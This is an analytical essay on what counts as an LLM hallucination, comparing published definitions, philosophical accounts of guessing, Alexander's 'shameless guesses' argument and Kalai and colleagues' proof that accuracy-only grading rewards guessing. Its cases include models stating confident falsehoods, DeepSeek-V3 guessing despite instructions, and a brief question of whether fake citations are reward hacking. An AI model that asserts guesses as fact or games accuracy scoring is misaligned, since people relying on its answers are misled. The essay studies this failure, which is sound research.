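*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the common definition of hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", and OpenAI's definition is nearly the same. An output is plausible if it reads well and a reader could believe it. If a model gave someone's birthday as 45 July, the answer would be unsupported, false and unhedged, but it would fail the plausibility condition because no one would believe it. It might well count as a hallucination under Ji and colleagues' older definition, which covers text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

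Kim and colleagues reject surface plausibility as a condition because current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output would meet it. This is a good argument against requiring fluency. Requiring *believability*, however, would exclude some fluent answers, such as "45 July".

Whether an answer is believable depends on the reader. GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 looks fine at a glance but absurd to anyone who notices that 1,000 × 100 is already 100,000. "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is a believable translation only to readers who can't read the Chinese. A definition that requires plausibility should therefore specify a reader, but the usual definitions don't.

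### Confidence

Kim and colleagues judge a response's confidence by its tone, calling it confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. The answer "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" isn't a hallucination under a definition that requires this kind of confidence, even if it is false, unsupported and plausible.

The main argument for the condition is that an unhedged error is more dangerous than a hedged one, because the reader has no warning that the answer may need checking. NIST notes that people often believe false content because of its confident tone, and gives the example of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis from a false summary of a patient's records.

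Yona and colleagues also argue that if every error is a hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating only by declining to answer. It will then withhold many correct answers too, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time had to discard 52% of its correct answers to get its error rate down to 5%. If it hedged instead, users would still get those correct answers, and the hedged errors would be what Yona and colleagues call hypotheses.

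One could reply that tone is a matter of style and weak evidence of how certain the model was, as in the invented birthday example. If a developer instructed a model to begin every answer with "I'm not sure, but", its rate of confident errors would fall to zero, even if its answers were wrong just as often and its probabilities for them hadn't changed.

Yona and colleagues point out that hedging every answer equally is uninformative, and they want each hedge to reflect the model's internal confidence in that answer. They define a hallucination as incorrect information "delivered without appropriate qualification". Whether a qualification is appropriate then depends on the model's internal confidence, which the reader can't see. Common misconceptions are also an awkward case for this definition. A model that is nearly certain of a false claim and states it flatly has matched its tone to its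 internal confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" but still count them as hallucinations.

Kim and colleagues' formal rule is odd in a different way, because it labels questions rather than single answers. They ask a model each question in many wordings and settings. If the model never answers correctly and hedges at least once, they label the question "expressed uncertainty" and not a hallucination. A user who got one of the unhedged false answers would have no warning.

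The confidence condition describes the danger to a reader fairly well but describes the model badly. It groups a birthday to which the model assigns a 4% probability with a misconception to which it assigns near certainty, and it separates two equally uncertain birthdays if only one comes with a hedge.

### A definition relative to a reference world

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to fit all these uses into one formula. They begin with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general factual questions might not, because the answer is true.

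Their proposal is that hallucination is inaccurate world modelling that the user can observe. The definition has three main ingredients:

- The *reference world*, W, determines what counts as true for the task. It might be a document, the real world or the current state of a web page.
- The *view*, V, is the part of W that the model can see.
- The *conflict policy*, P, determines which source wins when sources disagree.

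Together, W and P give a truth function, T, which marks each claim c made in response to an input x as true, false or unknown. An output y then contains a hallucination relative to W and P if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

For example, a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature hallucinates relative to the real world, where Jon Fosse won. The same definition also covers a program that tries to press a "Submit" button on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

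In the misprint case, if W is the annual report and P makes the document the only authority, "The company opened in 1978" is true, so it isn't a hallucination, while "1987" would be. If W is instead the company's real history and P puts the real world above any document, "1978" is false and the model has hallucinated.

Whether the outdated answer is a hallucination also depends on the choice of W. It is a hallucination if W is the world in July, when the user asks, because the model has named the wrong prime minister. The answer is true if W is the world in March, when the training text ended.

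So the definition allows opposite labels for the same answer and has no rule for choosing between them. But it makes the disagreement easier to locate. If a developer reports 40% fewer hallucinations, we can ask which reference world and which conflict policy the developer used. Once these are fixed, they determine the label, and sometimes a program can assign it. Liu and colleagues propose using chess, where a program that has the position of every piece can check a model's claim that White can capture the queen.

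But two people who disagree about the misprint could both adopt the definition and then disagree about W. To settle that, they would need to know what the user wanted to find out, which the formula takes as given. Liu and colleagues partly accept this, since they offer their definition as a common template, not as the one true definition.

The formula has trouble with some of the cases it should cover. It counts only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones, but many of Maynez and colleagues' extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts. If W is the article about "Mr Juncker", then "Jean-Claude" is unknown and so isn't a hallucination. It is a hallucination under the older definition, which the formula is meant to include. Liu and colleagues could treat the article as a complete description, as they do in their own summarization example, so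 that anything it omits is false. The formula would then count "Jean-Claude" as a hallucination, but only by marking Juncker's real first name as false.

The formula also doesn't fully match their explanation of it. They say they want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases where a model may be uncertain but training or the prompt has made it sound sure. But the formula depends only on the claims in the output, so it can't distinguish these causes. It counts the birthday as a hallucination relative to the real world, while their explanation may exclude it, since three different dates in three attempts suggest that the model had no settled picture of when Kalai was born. Yona and colleagues, however, most want to apply the term to unhedged answers from an uncertain model.

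Liu and colleagues give a reason for not making confidence central. Suppose a program's internal picture of a web page lacks a button that is on the page. A well-calibrated program may report that it is unsure how to continue, and so avoid a false claim, but it still can't finish the task because its picture is wrong.

### Any mismatch with a ground-truth function

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a much simpler definition. They assume a ground-truth function f that gives exactly one correct output, f(s), for every input text s. Let h⁽ⁱ⁾ be a model h after i training examples. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage i of training, there is at least one input s for which

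h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s).

The formula has no condition about support, plausibility or tone. Xu and colleagues write that hallucination is "in essence an erroneous output", so here the word means "error". The formula is slightly broader, because it also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination when f(s) is a date, and "It's Paris" when f(s) is "Paris". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) fixes this by giving each input a set of acceptable outputs and counting only outputs outside the set as hallucinations. The set can include several wordings of an answer, and "I don't know" if we want to allow it.

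Xu and colleagues chose their definition to prove that hallucination is inevitable. They list the models, including every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that each f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ's output on sᵢ, which makes every model wrong on at least one input. If each f(sᵢ) instead differs from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

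The proof is correct, but it constructs the ground-truth function to contradict the models. It shows that no model can match every possible ground-truth function, not that a model must get Kalai's birthday wrong. Even if a model gets infinitely many inputs wrong, those inputs could be so rare in practice that users almost never see them.

The theorem uses one definition of hallucination, so applying it to another causes problems. Cossio starts from "plausible yet nonfactual content" and then cites the theorem to show that hallucination is an innate limitation of language models. But by Xu and colleagues' definition, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything hallucinates on every question that has some other answer. It never produces plausible false content, so by Cossio's first definition it never hallucinates. The model is useless, but it shows that the theorem doesn't make plausible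 falsehoods inevitable.

This definition also doesn't specify which standard to use. The prime minister question can be worded the same way in March and July, so f can return only one name unless the input includes the date. In the misprint case, f could return either year.

### The definitions applied to the five cases

All five answers are false, believable and unhedged, so they are all hallucinations under any definition that requires only some combination of falsity, plausibility and assertive tone. Those definitions differ only on other answers, such as "45 July" or a hedged date. The table shows whether each answer is a hallucination under each definition. The results for Xu and colleagues' definition assume that f gives the answer that is true when the user asks.

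| Definition | The birthday | The common misconception | The outdated fact | The misprint | The reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues: the supplied document doesn't support it | No document | No document | No document | No | No document |
| HalluLens: inconsistent with the training data or the input | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI and Cossio: plausible but false | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
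| NIST, Kim and colleagues, Yona and colleagues: confident and false | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, if W is the world now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, if W is the supplied document or, without one, the world at the cutoff | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues: any mismatch with f | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

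## What makes an answer a guess

Most definitions of "hallucination" cover both the birthday and the common misconception, although the model had almost no information about the first and plenty of false text about the second. "Guess" seems better suited to telling them apart. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that we should use it for false answers generally, because models give them for the same reason that students write something down in an exam. Whether this is right depends on what a guess is, and philosophers disagree about that.

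### Guessing as an act and as a state

"Guessing" can mean the act of giving an answer without knowing it, or the state of having a low credence (degree of belief) in the answer one would give. The two usually go together, as when a student with no idea fills in C. But a nervous student might get a whole history exam right from half-forgotten lessons while thinking each answer unlikely to be correct. She is in the state of guessing, though some philosophers would say that she knows the answers. The act can also occur without the state, as when someone who has often read that people use only 10% of their brains repeats it without knowledge and without any doubt.

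That last example shows a problem with defining a guess as an answer given without knowledge. Nobody can know a falsehood, so every false answer would be a guess, and we would learn nothing from calling a particular error one. A better test is whether the answer would have counted as knowledge if it had been true. By this test, DeepSeek-V3's answer about Kalai's birthday was a guess, because it gave a different date each time and so wouldn't have known the birthday even if it really were 3 July. The answer based on the misprint wasn't a guess, because if the company really had opened in 1978, anyone who read that in the annual report would have known it.

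*Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) reviews several philosophers who have treated guessing as a poor sort of performance. L. Jonathan Cohen called guessing "a substitute for proper reasoning" and thought people sometimes say they are guessing to avoid responsibility for a claim. Gendin held that people who guess consider their evidence too weak for knowledge. For Sosa, someone making a mere guess aims at the truth without also judging that the attempt is reliable enough to make.

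Horowitz uses the word "guess" much more broadly, to mean choosing an answer when only all-or-nothing answers are allowed and the aim is to choose a true one. If you had to pick between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars outside will all be green Toyotas", you would pick the Toyotas, even though you're nearly certain they won't appear. If the choice were between green cheese and "an apple is a fruit", you would pick the apple without hesitating. Both picks are guesses in this sense, so you can guess an answer that you know and are sure of. Horowitz accepts that readers who find this odd can treat the definition as a stipulation.

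The stipulation is meant to explain how a degree of belief can be right or wrong. A 4% credence supports some guesses over others, even though it is neither true nor false. Given two options, your credences "license" whichever one you find at least as likely as the other. When one option is true and the other false, your credences are accurate insofar as they license the true one.

This separates two of our cases if we treat token probabilities as credences. The invented model that gives 3 July a probability of 4% should choose "not 3 July" if forced to choose between that and "3 July", and "not 3 July" is true. A model that gives a misconception a probability of 95% should choose the misconception over its negation, and the misconception is false. Both models answer the open question incorrectly, but only the second also gets the yes-or-no question wrong.

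The first model does seem to contradict itself, since it answers "3 July" to one question and "no" to "Is it 3 July?" *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that this is a real problem for theories of guessing. Your best guess should be the answer you find most likely, and your guesses should be consistent with one another, but in this case you can't meet both requirements.

Horowitz's rule also assumes that the guesser has to choose. DeepSeek-V3 didn't have to, because the researchers had told it to respond only if it knew. The rule is for picking a date when we must name one, so it doesn't help us decide whether to name one at all.

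### Accuracy against informativeness

An open question can be answered vaguely or exactly. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so a model that answered "in autumn" would have been right, though less helpful than one that gave the correct day. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that guessers try to balance being right with being informative.

In the main example, an applicant called Latif will go to one of four law schools. The chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. If someone asks where he will go, "Yale" is a natural guess, even though it is probably false, and "Yale or Harvard" is fine too. "Not Yale" is a strange answer, although it has a 62% chance of being true. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, because it leaves out Harvard while including two less likely schools. A theory that we guess whatever is probable enough can't explain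 this pattern.

Dorst and Mandelkern give each answer p an expected value:

E(p) = P(p) × J^q

Here P(p) is the probability that p is true, and q is the share of the possible answers that p rules out. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values being informative. A false answer is worth nothing. q is 3/4 for "Yale", which rules out three of the four schools, and 1/2 for "Yale or Harvard", which rules out two. When J is 5, "Yale or Harvard" scores 1.52 and "Yale" scores 1.27. "Yale" is the better guess when J is above 10.25. Dorst and Mandelkern allow any value of J, so both guesses are reasonable. But no value of J makes "Harvard" the best guess, because "Yale" is equally informative and more likely.

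For the birthday, suppose there are 365 possible answers, all equally likely, and that autumn runs from September to November, which is 91 days. If J is 10:

- "15 June" scores (1/365) × 10^(364/365) ≈ 0.03.
- "In autumn" scores (91/365) × 10^(274/365) ≈ 1.40.
- "Some day of the year" scores 1 × 10^0 = 1.

"In autumn" is about 50 times as good an answer as "15 June", and "15 June" is also much worse than saying nothing of substance. J would have to be above about 88 million for "15 June" to be better than "in autumn". For a single date to be the best possible answer, it would have to be better than any pair of dates. A pair is twice as likely to include the right day, so J^(1/365) would have to be greater than 2, which means J would have to be greater than 2^365, a number with 110 digits.

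The theory permits "15 June" as a guess, but only for someone who values precision to an absurd degree. If the guesser vaguely remembers that the birthday is in autumn, "15 June" is a bad guess however much they value precision, because each autumn date is just as precise and more likely.

These numbers depend on how Dorst and Mandelkern measure informativeness. "15 June" rules out 364 days and "15 or 16 June" rules out 363, so their formula treats the two answers as nearly equal, but someone who has to book a restaurant may find the second much less useful. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) keeps the trade-off between accuracy and precision but replaces the expected-value calculation with something simpler.

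Dorst and Mandelkern are mainly interested in guessing as a state, which for them means having something as your answer to a question, whether your credence in it is high or low. They distinguish this from saying a guess aloud, which can respond to other pressures. If someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should say "457" or some other number, even if you have very little idea. If they threaten to punch you for a mistake, you should keep quiet, even if you do have an idea. Neither response reveals how much you value precision. Likewise, a bare date from a model may reflect how developers scored its answers in training more than its state. DeepSeek-V3's instructions were closer to the second threat, though, and it still named a date.

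### Whether beliefs are also guesses

*Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín, 2022) rejects the contrast drawn so far between guesses and beliefs. On this view, thinking that something is so is roughly the same as guessing that it is the answer to the question at hand. If you guess that Latif will go to Yale, then you think he will. Holguín argues that such a thought can be rational however low your credence is, as long as the guess isn't arbitrary in a certain sense. Since there are strong reasons to hold that thinking is the same as believing, the same would be true of belief.

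The requirement about arbitrariness matters for the birthday, because the invented model gave 25 dates 4% each and so had no more reason to choose 3 July than any of the other 24. Another model might give 3 July 4% and every other day about 0.26%. It would be wrong just as often, but 3 July would be by far its most probable date. On Holguín's view, only the second model's guess looks like a rational thought, if a model can have thoughts. We therefore can't judge how good a guess is from its probability alone.

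Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) take a more moderate position in *Belief is weak*, arguing that believing something, in the everyday sense, only requires thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. People say things like "I'm not sure it'll rain, but I think it will." By this standard, a date held with 4% confidence isn't a belief, one held with 60% confidence could be, and neither is held confidently enough to state without a hedge.

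Dorst and Mandelkern disagree about the last part. They think the basic rule of conversation is to say your best guess, and people do say "He'll end up at Yale" without being at all certain. Their view is more convincing for predictions than for birthdays. Everyone knows that Latif hasn't chosen yet, so the listener doesn't expect certainty. Someone who asks for a date of birth generally expects the other person to know it or to admit that they don't.

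Other philosophers think ordinary belief is stronger than this. In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke objects that the evidence for weak belief comes from how we use the words "think" and "believe", and that we use other everyday expressions for belief differently. In *On Believing and Being Convinced*, Silva treats believing, being sure and being certain as different thresholds on one scale of conviction. In *Thinking and being sure*, Goodman and Holguín (2022) separate what we merely think, such as that it will rain sometime this month, from what we are sure of, such as our own names.

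If the weak view is correct, then "the model was only guessing, it didn't believe its answer" is a confused excuse, because guessing an answer may be all there is to believing it. The speaker probably means that the model wasn't sure, which we can check by looking at its token probabilities or how often its sampled answers agree.

### Alexander's argument for "shameless guesses"

In school exams, Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions when he didn't know the answer, but never on questions that asked for a written answer, although a guess could have been right there too. He reckons that Thomas Edison is the answer to 10% of "who invented" questions in American history, and that "John Smith" would be right about once in 10,000 times. Even a made-up essay has some minute chance of full marks. In his sample essay, Edison invents the cotton gin (a machine that separates cotton fibre from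 seeds) in 1910 and so makes the alcoholic kind of gin cheaper. Most students would be too embarrassed to hand this in, but he argues that models have no shame to stop them.

The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so the best strategy is always to answer.
2. Models keep to this strategy when people use them.
3. A model gives its real best guess "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small".

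Commenters on the essay objected to the first premise. In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, rather than choosing one token and having it marked right or wrong. The penalty (called the loss) is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Any probability given to wrong tokens leaves less for the right one, which increases the loss.

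Suppose the evidence leaves two dates equally likely. A model that gives each a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whichever is right. A model that gives one of them 99% has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.61 if it is wrong, or 2.31 on average. So pretraining heavily penalizes a confident wrong guess. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are mostly well calibrated.

The objection is correct, but part of the premise still holds. Pretraining penalizes misplaced confidence, but it doesn't reward a model for admitting ignorance. As one commenter pointed out, a model's own uncertainty doesn't affect how certain the writer it is predicting was. A biographer who gives a date of birth has normally looked it up. If a model has no information about the date, its best option is to spread its probability evenly over all 365 days, for a loss of 5.9. If it instead puts 90%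 on "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates, its loss rises to 8.2, because the biography does contain a date. The model learns to give each date a suitably low probability, and the software then samples one and prints it with no sign of uncertainty.

Another commenter objected that this describes a base model, which hardly anyone uses, and that developers later train models not to make things up. Alexander partly agrees. He says a model begins by making things up all the time, and post-training reduces this to a rate the company will accept. The size of the reduction depends on how developers score answers during post-training, and Kalai and colleagues have proved that common grading schemes reward guessing.

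The second premise holds for some models more than others. DeepSeek-V3 guessed despite its instructions, whereas a commenter observed that most people can easily stop guessing if you ask them to and promise not to penalize blank answers. But OpenAI's models differ widely in how often they abstain on SimpleQA, which shows that the habit isn't fixed.

The third premise is what makes the answers *guesses* as opposed to mistakes. It has two problems even for uncertain answers. The first is that the printed answer may not be the model's best guess. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a five-horse race in which Ajax has a 40% chance of winning, Benji 38%, Cody 18%, Dusty 3% and Ember 1%. If a model has these probabilities and the software samples at temperature 1, it will name Dusty 3% of the time, though "Dusty" is a terrible guess by every account above. This doesn't matter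 in the invented birthday example, because the 25 dates are equally likely.

The other problem concerns long answers. A commenter argued that nobody could be *guessing* an entire scientific paper, complete with title, year and authors, because the odds are hopeless. But the model produces the reference one token at a time. If it makes 20 uncertain choices and gives each chosen token a probability of 50%, each choice is a reasonable guess, while the whole reference has a probability of about one in a million. The sampling loop never multiplies those probabilities together, so the low probability of the whole answer doesn't show that the model represents, in any form, that the answer is unlikely.

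Alexander cites research that found deception-related activity inside models as they made things up, as evidence that the models were aware of doing so. One commenter replied that an internal difference isn't the same as awareness, and mentioned brain-imaging studies in which people's brains responded differently to true and false memories even though the people couldn't tell them apart.

Even if we grant the premise for the birthday, it fails for the common misconception. In that case, token probability, agreement across samples and stated confidence are all high, so the chance of being right is not "very small" by any of these measures. Such errors are also too common to ignore, judging by the stable errors that Meyer and colleagues found in their small trivia test. Alexander's essay explains one kind of false answer fairly well, but its title applies the explanation to all of them.

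### How far the word stretches

One could defend the title by calling the misconception a confident guess. Some commenters had already doubted that there is a sharp line between guesses and beliefs, or even between guesses and knowledge. Alexander replied that he was philosophically inclined to agree. He doesn't think anyone knows anything with complete certainty, so he believes "Paris is the capital of France" at only 99.99999%. He wrote that asserting this is fundamentally the same act as asserting something he believes at 10%, apart from some important social rules about how to phrase a claim and whether to make it at all. Models don't treat the two cases differently because training doesn't effectively teach them to.

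The distinction matters even though the reply is right that there is no sharp line. Short and tall people also differ, though no exact height separates them. A well-calibrated speaker who asserts things at 10% confidence is wrong nine times in ten, while one who asserts things at 99.99999% confidence is wrong once in ten million. The social rules exist largely because listeners need to know which kind of speaker they are hearing.

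The reply also weakens the essay, because "false answers are guesses" is interesting only if some other answers aren't guesses. If "Paris" is also a guess, then models always guess, and guessing can't explain why a particular answer is false.

I think the trouble begins earlier, when the essay describes training as guessing, with "prediction" as the polite term for it.

Predicting the next word is different from guessing at a fact. A commenter pointed out that even an expert on cotton gins has almost no chance of predicting the exact words of a teacher's model essay, because the expert knows who invented the machine but not how the teacher phrased it. Another commenter counted three guesses by the student ("Thomas", "Edison" and "1910") in the sentence "The cotton gin was invented by Thomas Edison in 1910", and treated the other seven words as choices of phrasing. A model predicts all ten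 words in the same way, but only those three bear on whether it had the facts.

Horowitz and Holguín would both allow an answer given with 95% confidence to be a guess, but on their accounts, calling it a guess doesn't suggest doubt. Alexander's argument depends on that suggestion, so he can't use the word in their sense. In everyday speech, the percentage alone doesn't determine whether an answer is a guess. If you roll a 20-sided die and I say it won't land on 1, I have a 95% chance of being right, and "guess" is a good word for what I did. But if I misremember a colleague's surname with 95% confidence, most people would say I made a mistake.

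The earlier test, whether the answer would have been knowledge if true, helps explain the difference. Suppose someone asks a model which language an obscure Brazilian poet wrote in. The model has no information about this poet, but nearly all Brazilian poets write in Portuguese, so it assigns "Portuguese" a probability of 95%. The poet in fact wrote in German. The model's high confidence was reasonable, but it was based on what is true of Brazilian poets in general. Even if the answer had been true, many philosophers would hesitate to call it knowledge, just as they hesitate to say that you know your lottery ticket will lose. The answer can therefore fairly be called a guess.

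The common misconception is different because the training text contains the claim that the model repeats. If the ambulance had originated where so many sources place it, a person who had read those sources would know where it originated. Since it didn't, that person is misinformed, and calling the answer a "guess" would hide the fact that the error came from the sources. The outdated fact is similar if the information is recent enough. In July, a person who last read the news in March can probably still know who the prime minister is, if no one new has taken office. After five years without news, the same answer would be a guess.

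The reworded question doesn't fit either description well. The model had support for the right answer and, as far as anyone can tell, little for the wrong one, so the wrong answer is a guess by the knowledge test. But by the low-credence standard, it isn't a guess if the model is highly certain of it, as with some of the answers Simhi and colleagues collected.

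## How training and grading reward guessing

Alexander's essay assumes that training rewards guessing. The best-known argument for a similar claim comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint behind the birthday case. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published the final version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues claim that pretraining produces a model that makes false statements even if everything in its training text is true. They also claim that later training could remove these errors, but the usual way of grading models gives developers a reason not to.

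"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. Its proofs hold wherever the line between them is drawn, so they don't depend on a disputed definition of "hallucination". To apply the results to hallucination, the paper counts any plausible text with at least one falsehood as an error, and "I don't know" as valid.

### Telling valid text from errors

The first claim starts from the idea that a model can't reliably avoid errors unless it can tell them apart from valid text. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test of this ability in which half the items come from the same error-free source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take the test without further training by labelling a text "valid" if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

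Let err_iiv be the share of items that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of the model's own output that is wrong. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Ignoring the two corrections at the end, a model makes errors at least twice as often as it fails the test. |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| is the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other correction, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those texts occur in the source.

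For example, suppose the model has to state a birthday it has never seen, and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date "not valid". It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

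The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. A false text above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Valid texts below the cutoff also lead to errors. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the cutoff as the source does. There are too few valid texts to take up much of that probability, so most of it goes to errors.

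A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the formula, because such a model writes "I don't know" far more often than the source does, which makes δ large. Pretraining tends to remove this mismatch, because if δ isn't zero, the model can reduce its loss by scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the cutoff up or down together.

δ measures how well calibrated a model is when predicting text, which differs from how well calibrated it is when judging its own answers. A model that declines every question about obscure birthdays predicts biographies badly, but its confidence in its answers may be perfectly calibrated.

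The result therefore applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program could avoid it by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Xu and colleagues concluded that hallucination is inevitable, partly because they count "I don't know" as an error whenever an answer exists.

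The formula is useful because researchers know a lot about why programs misclassify things. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can learn it and rarely makes spelling mistakes. Counting letters is harder for a model that reads tokens. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn each one from its training data.

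### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues prove that when facts follow no pattern, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model might have memorized all the birthdays it saw only once. Their share of the birthday statements is used to estimate how much the training text has left out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird is a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

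The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on a neat trick. An unseen birthday has no effect on training, so we can pretend that someone picks it at random after training has finished. No training method can then do better than chance. With a probability of at least 99%, the result is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

sr is the once-seen share, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is 364 for birthdays. The term with N lowers the bound noticeably unless there is a lot of data. If sr is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed error rate is at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18.9% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method whose error rate is barely above sr. It memorizes every answer it has seen, abstains on unseen questions as often as the source does, and otherwise picks an answer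 at random.

The theorem assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate could be much lower than 20%. The general pattern still seems right. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, and Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted relationship.

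Most books and articles are listed in many places, such as CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result gives only a minimum rate of hallucination, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. This reply is consistent with their result, but it means that counting the facts that appear only once doesn't explain one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination.

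### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when it hasn't seen a person's birthday. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random date therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, and any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

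Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and models. OpenAI's summary of the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations." *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route. Post-training often uses a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. People often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so the reward model learns to rate confident answers higher.

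It is still unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of information and a reward for answering as causes, but don't separate the two empirically. It proposes comparing questions about real but obscure items with questions that have no answer. A model would have about as much trouble retrieving an answer in either case, but the honest reply would differ. The paper presents this proposal as a complement to Kalai and colleagues' theory, not a correction of it.

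The best evidence from Kalai and colleagues comes from comparing two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They asked each question first as written, then with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would receive credit.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
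| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore been fairly good at choosing when to abstain, and it ranked lower on accuracy because it abstained. The comparison doesn't show that grading caused o4-mini to guess.

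### The correctness threshold

The obvious remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the *correctness threshold*, t. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the best choice depends on the penalty:

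| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 0.9. A grader can create the same incentive without penalties by giving partial credit of t for abstaining, because a model should then answer only if its chance of full credit is above t.

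A very small penalty is enough to discourage the worst guesses. For the invented model with a 4% chance of getting the birthday right, abstaining scores better on average once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.042 points. In the comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points.

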